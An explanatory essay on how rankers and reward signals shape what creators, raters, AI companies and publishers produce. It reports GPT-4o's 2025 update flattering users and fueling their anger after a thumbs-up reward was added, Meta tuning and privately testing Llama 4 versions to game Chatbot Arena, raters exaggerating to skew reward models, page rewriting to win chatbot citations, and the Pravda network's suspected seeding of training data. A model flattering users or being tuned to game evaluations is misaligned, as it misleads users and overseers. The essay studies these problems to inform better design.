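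More attention appears to have a larger effect. Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, studied two billion Reddit posts and counted a post as viral if it reached the top fifth for attention. Over the following month, people whose posts went viral published 183 percent more posts per day than they otherwise would have. For about 9,000 creators on TikTok, the increase was 190 percent.

Srinivasan argues that a gain in skill doesn't explain the jump in people's output after a viral post, because the jump was sudden and then faded, while a gain in skill should last. Money could explain it on TikTok, which pays some successful creators, but is a less likely explanation on Reddit, where most people are anonymous and earn nothing.

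Srinivasan also ran a Reddit experiment in which bots added AI-written comments to people's posts. Three comments led people to publish 15 percent more posts over the next week. Six comments had no effect on average, partly because Reddit users disliked more of them and more often accused the accounts of being bots. In the Reddit data on viral posts, the first 20 upvotes (Reddit's version of likes) raised output substantially, and the next 200 added much less. A ranker that spreads attention widely might therefore get more posts from the same audience than one that concentrates it on a few popular users.

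Producers also respond to the other people's work that the ranker shows them. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment on a large video platform in January 2021. For eight days, the platform stopped recommending a small group of very popular creators to 10 percent of its users. Those users watched 1.34 percent less video than a control group but uploaded 2.71 percent more. Their own videos did no better than before, so the extra uploads can't have been a response to extra attention. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a feed full of stars discourages ordinary users from uploading because the competition looks too strong. As in the Twitter experiment, the result concerns how much people made and doesn't show whether the kind of content changed.

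### Why A/B tests miss most adaptation

An A/B test gives a random group of users a new ranker and compares them with a group that keeps the old one. It measures selection well but adaptation badly, because creators make the same posts for both groups.

Suppose the designer of the imaginary platform wants to cut the ranker's weight on bait from 2 to 0, and tries this on 1 percent of readers. Creators still earn the old reward from the other 99 percent, so the average reward for a unit of bait falls only to 1.98. Creators reduce bait from 2 to 1.98, and the value each reader gets rises from 0 to 0.01. Both groups read the same posts, so they gain equally and the test shows no difference. If the designer made the change for everyone, bait would fall to 0 and the value each reader gets would rise to 1.

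A bigger test doesn't solve this. With half of all readers on the new ranker, the reward for bait falls to 1, creators cut bait to 1, and readers in both groups get 0.5. The measured difference is still zero, but the control group no longer shows what the old platform was like.

The designer could assign creators, rather than readers, to groups, as Twitter did. That shows how creators respond to an advantage over other creators, but not what would happen if everyone got the same treatment. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by 16 would not change the order of tweets, so nobody would have a boost. The effect of the boost should shrink as more people receive it. In their experiment, boosted users were about 0.8 percent of Twitter's active users, which kept the harm to everyone else small but also made the test unlike a general launch.

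The video experiment detected adaptation because Zeng and colleagues counted uploads by the same people whose feeds changed. But it missed part of the effect of a full launch, because the hidden creators kept most of their audience during the test. They would have had far more reason to change their videos if the platform had stopped recommending them to anyone. A platform that looked only at watch time would have recorded the change as a failure.

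To measure adaptation across a whole market, researchers generally need a change that applies to everyone and something outside the platform to compare it with. Shen used print for this, as did Garz and Szucs, while Chiou and Tucker used Twitter. A designer could also change the ranker in one country or language at a time, if creators there mostly serve a local audience. Either approach takes longer than a normal A/B test.

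### What Facebook heard after 2018

No comparison of this kind shows how Facebook's best-known ranking change affected what producers made. In January 2018, the company said it would promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), an article in The Wall Street Journal, described internal documents about the results. Facebook's internal measure of success gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being, but the documents show that Facebook was also worried about a decline in comments and other engagement.

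That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to say that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative and half positive to 80 percent negative, and attributed the change to the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Facebook's data scientists wrote in a memo that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

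These accounts come from people who were adapting and describe the mechanism well, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the effect was. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and a party that has become more hostile may prefer to blame an algorithm. The Polish figure is one unnamed team's estimate of its own behavior, and we don't know what the party would have posted otherwise. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't separate the ranker's effect from that of voters who were already more willing to share attacks than policies.

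An outside analysis by Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender, described in a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes, supports only part of the Polish parties' account. After 2018, negative posts became more likely to get many shares, as the parties had said. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power and before the ranking change. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the fighting took place elsewhere, so his analysis doesn't refute the parties' account.

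The publishers' traffic figures need similar care. Hagey and Horwitz report that BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018 and Breitbart's by 46 percent. Chiou and Tucker used Twitter as a comparison and found no measurable effect of the 2018 change on visits from Facebook to news sites. However, their data end in March 2018, and their estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 19 percent to a rise of about 14 percent.

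Other research on the change has looked at the audience. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, find in Italian and US surveys that the change contributed to ideological extremism and to hostility between political camps. Shaw, an economist at the London School of Economics, uses the change to study how people engage with news. Neither study separates the effect of producers making different posts from the effect of Facebook selecting differently among the posts it already had.

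The parties had complained that the ranking rewarded them for attacking each other. Facebook replied publicly that a ranking change is not "the source of the world's divisions," which had been growing for decades. That may be true, but the parties' complaint was narrower. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering it when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had a team working on the problem.

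The documents are better evidence of what Facebook knew. By April 2019, its staff had recorded that publishers and parties were changing their posts to suit the ranking, and one data scientist had proposed limiting posts that spread through long chains of reshares. In spring 2020, Facebook gave predicted resharing less weight when ranking civic and health content. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider version but would not launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions," as Facebook measured them. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. The July 2022 announcement in Shen's study was a later step in the same effort.

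## How do users and raters shape the reward model that judges an AI?

Facebook's ranker learned mostly from what people did while reading. Chatbot companies also ask people directly which answers they prefer. The people who respond are producers too, because a model trains on their feedback, and some have reasons to distort it.

### From comparisons to a reward

Reward models are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a language model first learns to imitate example answers. The reward model then learns from raters' comparisons to give each answer a score, called a reward.

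Reward models commonly turn choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry formula. If two answers have rewards *r* and *s*, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

*e*^*r* / (*e*^*r* + *e*^*s*).

Equal rewards give each answer a 50 percent chance of being picked, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 percent chance. Training infers the rewards from raters' choices, so a kind of answer that they pick 73 percent of the time gets a lead of about 1. The method treats disagreement as noise around one shared preference, so a 60–40 split produces a lead of 0.4 whether every rater is slightly unsure or two firm camps disagree.

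Companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. Users also influence later models when they choose which chatbot text to publish. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weights on these signals shape the chatbot's behavior, much as the weights in X's code shape what creators post.

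### How one rater pulls an average

Suppose five raters say how cautious a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company trains it to match the average. Four of them want 3, 4, 5 and 6. The fifth, Dana, wants 7. If she says 7, the average is 5. She would have to say 17 to raise the average to 7, so she says 10, the highest score allowed.

| What the raters report | Average | Median |
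|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 (all honest) | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 (Dana exaggerates) | 5.6 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 (everyone exaggerates who can gain by it) | 5 | 5 |

In the last row the average returns to 5, but only because the raters' wishes are evenly spread. The raters disagree only mildly, but to the company they now look sharply divided. Dana also has a reason not to go back to honest ratings on her own, because the average would fall to 4.4.

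The median, the middle report, removes her reason to exaggerate. She can move it only by reporting less than 5, which would lower it.

Raters can also exaggerate when they choose between only two answers. A rater who mildly prefers formal answers might honestly choose the formal one in 60 percent of pairs, which gives formality a lead of 0.4. If she chooses it in 90 percent of pairs, the lead grows to 2.2. No single choice reveals the exaggeration, because she might have made any one of them honestly.

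*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related weakness in training that pools all raters' comparisons. When raters' tastes differ in ways the data don't record, pooling their comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Raters who understand this can help their favorite by ranking a strong rival lower than they honestly would.

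### What truthfulness costs

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a training method can remove raters' incentive to lie. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a result she likes better by misrepresenting her preferences, whatever the other raters do.

They show that two recent methods for learning from raters who disagree fail this test. The first method maximizes the raters' total benefit. In their example for it, the features could stand for brevity and warmth. One rater values only brevity and the other only warmth. Answer A has half a unit of each, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's reported total falls to 0.5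 and B wins. Her actual benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

A single dishonest rater can do much more damage than this. In another of their examples, every rater but one benefits from the first answer. The remaining rater gets a tiny benefit from the second answer, which also has a feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care intensely about that feature, she gets the second answer chosen, and the group's benefit drops to almost zero. This is a worst case, though. In a group of 101, it requires each of the 100 honest raters to care only a hundredth as much as the method allows anyone to claim.

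Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with *k* raters, no strategyproof method, meaning one that never rewards lying, can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit to the raters, however many comparisons it collects. They rely on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or confine the outcome to two fixed options. Suppose one rater out of ten decides, and she slightly prefers answer A to answer B, while the other nine love B and get nothing from A. The rule picks A, and the group gets about a tenth of what B would have given it. Choosing the deciding rater at random, the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), is fairer but is subject to the same limit.

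The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose therefore allows a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer, then takes the median across raters for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it computes a range of plausible medians and picks the behavior with the best worst-case result across that range. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons cut it in half.

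The guarantee holds only if the designer can adjust every feature independently, for example by making answers more complete without making them longer. It also needs a lot of data. One part of the possible shortfall grows with the number of raters, and going from 10 raters to 100 without increasing that part takes about 100 times as many comparisons from each rater.

The median also fails to reflect how strongly people feel. If six raters out of ten like jokes a little (+0.1 each) and four hate them (−1 each), the median favors jokes, although the total is −3.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median approaches the average as raters are added. That is true when tastes are evenly spread around the average, but if a thousand raters were split in the same proportions as these ten, the median would still favor jokes.

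### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study raters who give feedback repeatedly and want as much influence as possible. Each rater states the probability that one answer is better than another. The company later learns which answer its customers preferred and reduces each rater's weight in proportion to the squared error of her forecasts.

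This means raters do best by reporting what they believe. A rater who believes the probability is 0.7 and says so has an expected squared error of 0.21. If she says 1 instead, it rises to 0.3. Over time the most accurate raters come to have the most influence and, unlike with simple averaging, the gap between the system's average loss per round and that of the best single rater tends to zero.

The median fails here too, because each of these raters wants the company to use the number they submitted, whereas Dana cares about the result. The raters therefore submit numbers close to a common value, which may match nobody's opinion.

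Hao and Duan tested their method only on simulated raters with randomly generated preferences. The method also requires that the correct answer eventually become known. Customers can provide that answer when the question is what customers will like, but they can't settle how cautious a chatbot should be.

Another option is payments. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts a classic scheme that charges participants for the cost their reports impose on others. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) covers workers who seek either influence or money. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical.

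A paid rater who exaggerates does so knowingly, and she has presumably agreed to give her own judgment, so she deserves some blame for the result. But the designer decides how much raters gain by exaggerating. It would be unfair to blame a company for leaving some incentive to lie, given what it would have to give up to remove that incentive entirely. A company that averages extreme scores without ever checking them has a weaker excuse.

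### Listeners who train their recommendations

These papers prove what a strategic rater could gain, but they don't measure how many people behave this way. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues looked for similar behavior among music listeners in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). They built a music player, recruited 750 people, and analyzed data from 657 of them. They told half that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs at the end, and the other half that the study would be used to learn what the general population likes.

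Everyone then listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, Cen and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about how it worked. The player actually chose songs at random throughout, so differences in the recommendations couldn't explain any differences in behavior.

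People who were told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time mattered. Participants who were promised recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds and clicked more on the player's other controls.

Some of the first effect may be people following instructions. If they were trying to steer their recommendations, the information would probably have mattered more to those who had been promised some, and Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. The effect of promising recommendations is better evidence that people were steering, because the promise didn't tell anyone which buttons to press.

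The experiment counted ratings without checking whether they were sincere, so an increase in ratings doesn't show that people rated songs falsely. The evidence of false ratings comes from a survey afterwards. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm." Others ignored songs they liked so that the algorithm wouldn't recommend too many similar ones. About 47 percent described adapting their behavior on real platforms to influence what they would see later. That figure is rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results varied widely.

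Users can click to influence what the algorithm recommends next, as well as to react to a song. If likes rise after a platform changes its ranker, users may be enjoying the new recommendations, or they may be working harder to correct them. The platform can't tell which from the number of likes.

It is hard to blame the Blink-182 listener for this, because she promised the platform nothing and was trying to help it predict her taste. The designer decides whether the platform also trains on her thumbs-up to choose songs for other people.

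### When honest approval misleads

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. By then about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its fuller account, OpenAI said that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no figure for how much the ratings contributed.

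The imaginary platform from the first section shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Let *q* now be an answer's quality and *b* its flattery. The main signal measures the answer's value to the user, *q* − *b*/2, and the thumbs measure its appeal, *q* + 2*b*. Training maximizes a weighted average of the two, with weight *w* on the thumbs and 1 − *w* on the main signal, minus the same term as before, (*q*² + *b*²)/2. That term now represents a penalty for straying from the original model.

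The first bit of flattery gains 2*w* from the thumbs signal and loses (1 − *w*)/2 on the main signal, so it increases the total reward only if *w* is above 0.2. Suppose *w* starts at 0.1 and two separate changes each add 0.1. Either change alone leaves flattery at zero. Together they raise *w* to 0.3 and flattery to 0.25, while quality stays at 1. Users' approval then rises from 1 to 1.5, but the value they get falls from 1 to 0.875.

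This update would do well in an A/B test that counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the results of OpenAI's real A/B test also looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Nobody had gamed anything, since these users really did approve of the answers. A strategyproof method wouldn't have helped, because it protects only against false reports. Hao and Duan's method might even have made things worse, because it would have given more weight to a rater who correctly predicted that customers would enjoy flattery.

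Users helped cause the outcome, but they had no way to know what effect their ratings would have when combined with everyone else's. OpenAI knew much more. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it before launch. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

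In OpenAI's defense, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the testers were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. That makes the launch careless rather than reckless. The company didn't blame its users, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly." It also promised that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

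### When AI companies are the producers

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, people ask two unnamed chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. The leaderboard scores the models with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula, so it resembles a reward model trained on the public's votes. The AI companies that produce these models have far more money and expertise than a rater or a music listener.

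Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. A company could see how each version scored and publish only the best score. Even if all the versions were equally good, that score would be too high, because it would belong to the version with the luckiest votes. Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

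LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. That is correct, and the same random error is why picking the best of many scores raises the reported score. With margins of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical entries would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues found larger gains in simulations, but the size of those gains depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary. They also say only some companies knew they could test many versions, while LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

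New votes correct for luck, but a model tailored to the voters keeps its advantage. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. That looks more like gaming than improvement, although LMArena points out that an AI, not human voters, judged the test.

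In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, the operators wrote that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing." That is true if people vote for the answers that serve them best. People who tried the GPT-4o update, released that same spring, had also liked it.

Meta went further than testing by entering an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clear. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

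Testing many versions was within the rules, and a company that held back would have lost ground to rivals that didn't. Entering a special version without saying so plainly is much harder to excuse, because Meta knew which model it had entered and the public had no easy way to find out.

Only the operators could change the rules for everyone, and they have changed some. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, keeps the score of a model tested before release preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also requires a company that gets an early listing to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. But companies can still test several private versions and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit on these versions, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently.

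Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, suggest that leaderboards ask companies how many versions they tried and publish how many hidden attempts a claimed lead could survive. They also found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighboring models on a different board, the Open LLM Leaderboard, were too small to be statistically meaningful, even before allowing for hidden versions. A customer who chose one of those models over its neighbor because of its rank would have been misled even if every company had tried and entered only one model.

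## What changes when text is written for language models to read?

The companies on Chatbot Arena wanted people to vote for their models' answers, and website owners now want those models to quote their sites. A chatbot may retrieve a page while answering a question, or the chatbot's developer may include the page in the text used to train a new model. With retrieval, a change to the page can affect answers within days, and the answers usually link to the page, so the owner can see whether the change worked. Training takes much longer, mixes the page with a vast amount of other text, and usually leaves no link to it.

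### Pages written to be cited

In generative search, a search engine finds pages on a question, and a language model writes an answer from some of them and cites them. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization" for rewriting pages for such systems. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question, then had a language model rewrite one of them, chosen at random, for example to sound more authoritative or to include more statistics or quotations. They measured a page's visibility as the share of the answer's words that were in sentences citing it. A second version of the measure gave more weight to sentences near the top.

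The best methods raised visibility by up to 40 percent, and by up to 37 percent on Perplexity, a commercial service. These gains are relative. If five pages each have 20 percent of an answer, a 40 percent gain brings one page to 28 percent and leaves the other four with 18 percent each. If the owners of all five pages rewrite them equally well, each page still has 20 percent.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects the 40 percent figure as a general claim because it is the maximum on one measure in one setup. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine rewriting methods on six kinds of content and measured how early the model cited the page. Only 3 of the 54 combinations produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The order in which the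 model received the pages mattered far more. Putting a shopping page first moved its citation up by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 0.4 for the best rewriting method. Ordinary search optimization, which tries to get a page to the top of the retrieved list, therefore still helps.

Site owners can do better by working out what a particular system favors. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for this called AutoGEO. For each question, it takes the two pages whose visibility differed most and has a language model explain why. It then merges tens of thousands of explanations into a short list of rules, such as covering a topic comprehensively. Rewriting a page by these rules raised its share of Gemini's answers to research questions from 20 to about 43 percent. Hardt and colleagues described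 inferring secret rules, and AutoGEO in effect automates this.

The rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by about 80 percent. Rules for shopping questions overlapped much less with those for other questions, partly because the shopping rules favored step-by-step advice over explanation. Wu and colleagues call their method cooperative because the answers stayed about as good as before. That is mostly true, but Claude's results were uneven. One measure of its answers' faithfulness to their sources fell from 96.5 to 85.0 percent on research questions, though it rose from 53 to 76 percent on shopping questions.

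### Getting retrieved, and getting chosen

AutoGEO's tests assumed that the model would still receive the rewritten page. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested without that assumption. It put each rewritten page back into a collection of 171,000 documents and reran the whole search, in which a keyword search found results, one model reordered them, and another wrote the answer from the top ten. Rewriting the main text usually made pages perform worse. AutoGEO did worst, with the answer citing the page for 39 percent of questions, down from 50 percent before the rewrite. Its long rewrites diluted the words that people search for. Other methods replaced those words, in one case changing "eating" to "alimentary routines."

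These losses might be smaller in practice, for two reasons. Kim and colleagues chose only pages that were already in the top ten, so a change could push a page out of that group but couldn't bring one in. Keyword search is also unusually sensitive to wording. AutoGEO reduced a page's chance of reaching the first 20 results from 58 to 37 percent under keyword search, but only from 68 to 66 percent under a search method that compares meanings. Rewriting titles, summaries and other descriptive fields without changing the main text generally helped pages get retrieved.

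In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands, published six versions of each brand's product on a real website, and asked three current commercial systems, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to rank the versions. The versions had the same specifications and almost the same price, so only the descriptions and reviews could justify a preference. One version was written by a method that repeatedly revises its text in response to the rankings. That version came first for 66 to 76 percent of brands, compared with 17 percent expected by chance.

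However, the researchers gave the systems the addresses of the pages, so this result is weak evidence of whether an ordinary search would have found them. They had also used ChatGPT's rankings to tune the winning text. Any two of the systems picked the same winner for only 49 to 66 percent of brands. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, usually put the tuned version last and most often preferred the original.

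The same study gives a clear example of gaming. One method rewrites a page to include more statistics. An automatic check flagged all 80 product descriptions written this way for numbers that the specifications contradicted or didn't support. It flagged 6 of the 320 written with the other four methods. A seller who asks for more statistics without supplying any should expect a language model to make some up, and the seller is to blame for publishing them. The search company shares responsibility if its system ranks invented numbers above accurate descriptions without checking either.

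### When competitors optimize too

Puerto and colleagues also applied the same method to up to ten pages at once. The average gain fell steadily as more pages used it and approached zero when all of them did.

*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best tactic changes as well. In its test, each question had five pages, and up to four competitors had already rewritten theirs. An untouched page's visibility averaged 18.0 across the different levels of competition, compared with 20.0 when no competitor had rewritten anything. When all four competitors had rewritten their pages, a page that used a single standard method was less visible than an untouched page had been before the competition began.

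They then trained a small model to read all five pages and choose from the 32,768 possible combinations of 15 tactics. If the other pages were already full of statistics, for instance, it could try a different tactic. Its choices raised visibility to 32.6 when competitors had done nothing, and this fell by only 11 percent at the highest level of competition.

Rewriting made the pages less accurate, or at least less close to the originals. A language model scored the untouched pages 8.3 for faithfulness and the rewritten ones 4.9. Sourirajan and colleagues reply that the score penalizes any added material, including true additions, and that their instructions forbade inventing quotations, sources or unverifiable numbers. The first point is fair, but it means they can't say how much of the added material was true. They selected tactics for visibility alone, so the selection didn't favor true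 additions over false ones.

A small publisher that doesn't rewrite its pages for language models is in the same position as the creator on the imaginary platform who gives up bait when no one else does. It loses visibility, and other publishers rewrite their pages anyway. That is a reasonable excuse for rewriting a page, but not for inventing facts.

### A game in which the answer moves

A ranker compares pages with a question that stays the same whatever publishers write. In generative search, publishers also want their pages to match the answer, and the answer is made partly from their pages. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, by Dekel, Madmon, Tennenholtz and Kurland, turns this into a game. Each text is a point in space, and texts with similar content lie close together. A publisher's payoff is

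*u* = *r* − *λd*.

Here *r* is the publisher's share of the credit, which can be read as its chance of being first in the list of citations. *d* is the squared distance between its current text and the one it originally wanted to publish, and *λ* is how much it minds the difference. The shares always add up to 1, so publishers as a group can't gain credit by changing their texts, and they are worse off the further they drift from what they meant to write.

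The system's answer is an average of the texts it uses, sometimes mixed with the answer the model would give without them. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the text closest to the answer gets all the credit, and tied texts split it equally.

For example, suppose three publishers have texts at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on a line, and the answer is their average, 0.6. The middle publisher's text matches the answer, so it gets all the credit. The first publisher then moves to 0.65, halfway between the other two. This also moves the average to 0.65, so the first publisher now gets all the credit. If all three originally wanted to be at 0.5 and *λ* is 1, the penalty for moving is 0.15², or about 0.02, and the gain is 1. The second publisher can respond by moving halfway between its rivals, to 0.675, and the third can then do the same by moving to 0.6625. They can continue forever. The texts become nearly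 identical, but the credit keeps passing from one publisher to the next.

This game has an equilibrium that the publishers in the example never reach. If all three stayed at 0.5, each would get a third of the credit, and a publisher that moved alone would end up farther from the answer than the other two.

In other cases, no equilibrium exists. Suppose the question is at 1 and the system answers by averaging the two texts closest to it. One publisher's original text is at 1, and the other two publishers' texts start at 0. If both stay at 0, all three texts are equally far from the answer and each publisher gets a third of the credit. But if one of the two moves to 0.1, it becomes the second source and shares the credit equally with the first publisher. With *λ* = 1, its payoff rises from 0.33 to 0.49. The publisher left at 0 now gets nothing, so it moves to 0.2 and becomes the second source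 instead, with a payoff of 0.46.

The publishers can keep overtaking each other up to about 0.7, where the penalty for moving cancels out the half share of credit. The loser then does best to return to its original text at 0. The leader no longer needs to be so far ahead, so it can move back almost to 0 too, and the loser can then overtake it with a small move. Whatever positions the publishers choose, at least one of them would do better by moving.

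A gentler rule, which the paper calls the linear rule, is more stable. Under it, a publisher's credit falls gradually as its text gets farther from the answer than its rivals' texts. If the answer uses every publisher's text, then each time a publisher changes its text, a single quantity rises by exactly as much as that publisher gains. That quantity has a maximum, so if publishers make only changes that gain them more than some small fixed amount, they must eventually stop. This proof fails if the system uses only some of the texts, and the paper gives an example in which publishers keep changing their texts in an endless cycle. Web search always uses only some of the texts, so the guarantee fits a small specialist field better than the web.

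In simulations with five publishers, the winner-takes-all rule usually gave users the most relevant answers and citations, even though it almost never led to a stable outcome. Winning mattered so much that publishers changed their original texts a lot, which made the results more relevant but left the publishers worse off. When the answer came entirely from publishers' texts and not from the model's own knowledge, though, winner-takes-all gave less relevant answers than the gentler rules.

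A designer therefore has to decide how to weigh publishers' interests against users', which the model can't determine. The model also measures relevance only by distance, so a false page on the right subject would count as perfectly relevant.

### Telling improvement from manipulation

A search company could penalize pages that appear rewritten to win citations. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) explains that this tends to fail because good pages are often polished too, so a penalty on polish also pushes them down. In the paper's model, the company's best penalty shrinks as quality and manipulation become more correlated, and past a certain point it is zero. A penalty also gives publishers nothing useful to do instead. In a five-round simulation where the system only warned the answering model about suspicious pages, the rewritten pages accumulated unsupported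 claims.

In their alternative, the company also compares the old and new versions of a page and gives credit, up to a limit, for facts from the old version that are easier to find in the new one. It subtracts this credit from the page's suspicion score and shows the answering model the pages with the lowest scores first. In their example, an earbud seller earns credit for making the eight-hour battery life, sweat resistance and weight easier to find, but none for adding "industry-leading."

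Xu and colleagues report that this method beat the best alternative by 12.1 points on average, but the score they used is misleading. It is the sum of two percentages. The first is how much of a rewritten page's visibility the defense removes, and the second is how far the page's final visibility is from its original level. Suppose a page's visibility rises from 20 to 24 when its owner rewrites it, and the defense brings it back to 20. The defense has removed 4 of the 24, or 16.7 percent, and the second percentage is 0, so the score is 16.7. With no defense, the first percentage is 0 and the second is 20, so doing nothing scores higher than restoring the page's original visibility.

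Their direct measures of quality are better evidence and show smaller benefits. A language model gave the rewritten pages an average score of 0.760 under the new method and 0.741 under the next best. The answers scored 0.520 and 0.515.

The method held up fairly well when Xu and colleagues told the simulated publisher exactly how it worked. The publisher's attempts to exploit it lowered the score, but the easiest way to earn credit was still to bring out real facts from the page. Checking claims against the old version also prevents a publisher from using a second page to support claims on the first. But a new page can't earn credit because it has no old version, and a false claim already on the old page would count as supported.

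### Text meant for the training data

A publisher that wants to influence what a model learns, rather than what it retrieves, gets much less feedback. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published more than three million articles a year. Because few people seemed to read them, the nonprofit suggested that the articles might be meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming."

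In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found far less repetition in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, where four chatbots repeated disinformation in about 5 percent of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8 percent. These references mostly came up on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the main problem was a shortage of good sources rather than successful manipulation.

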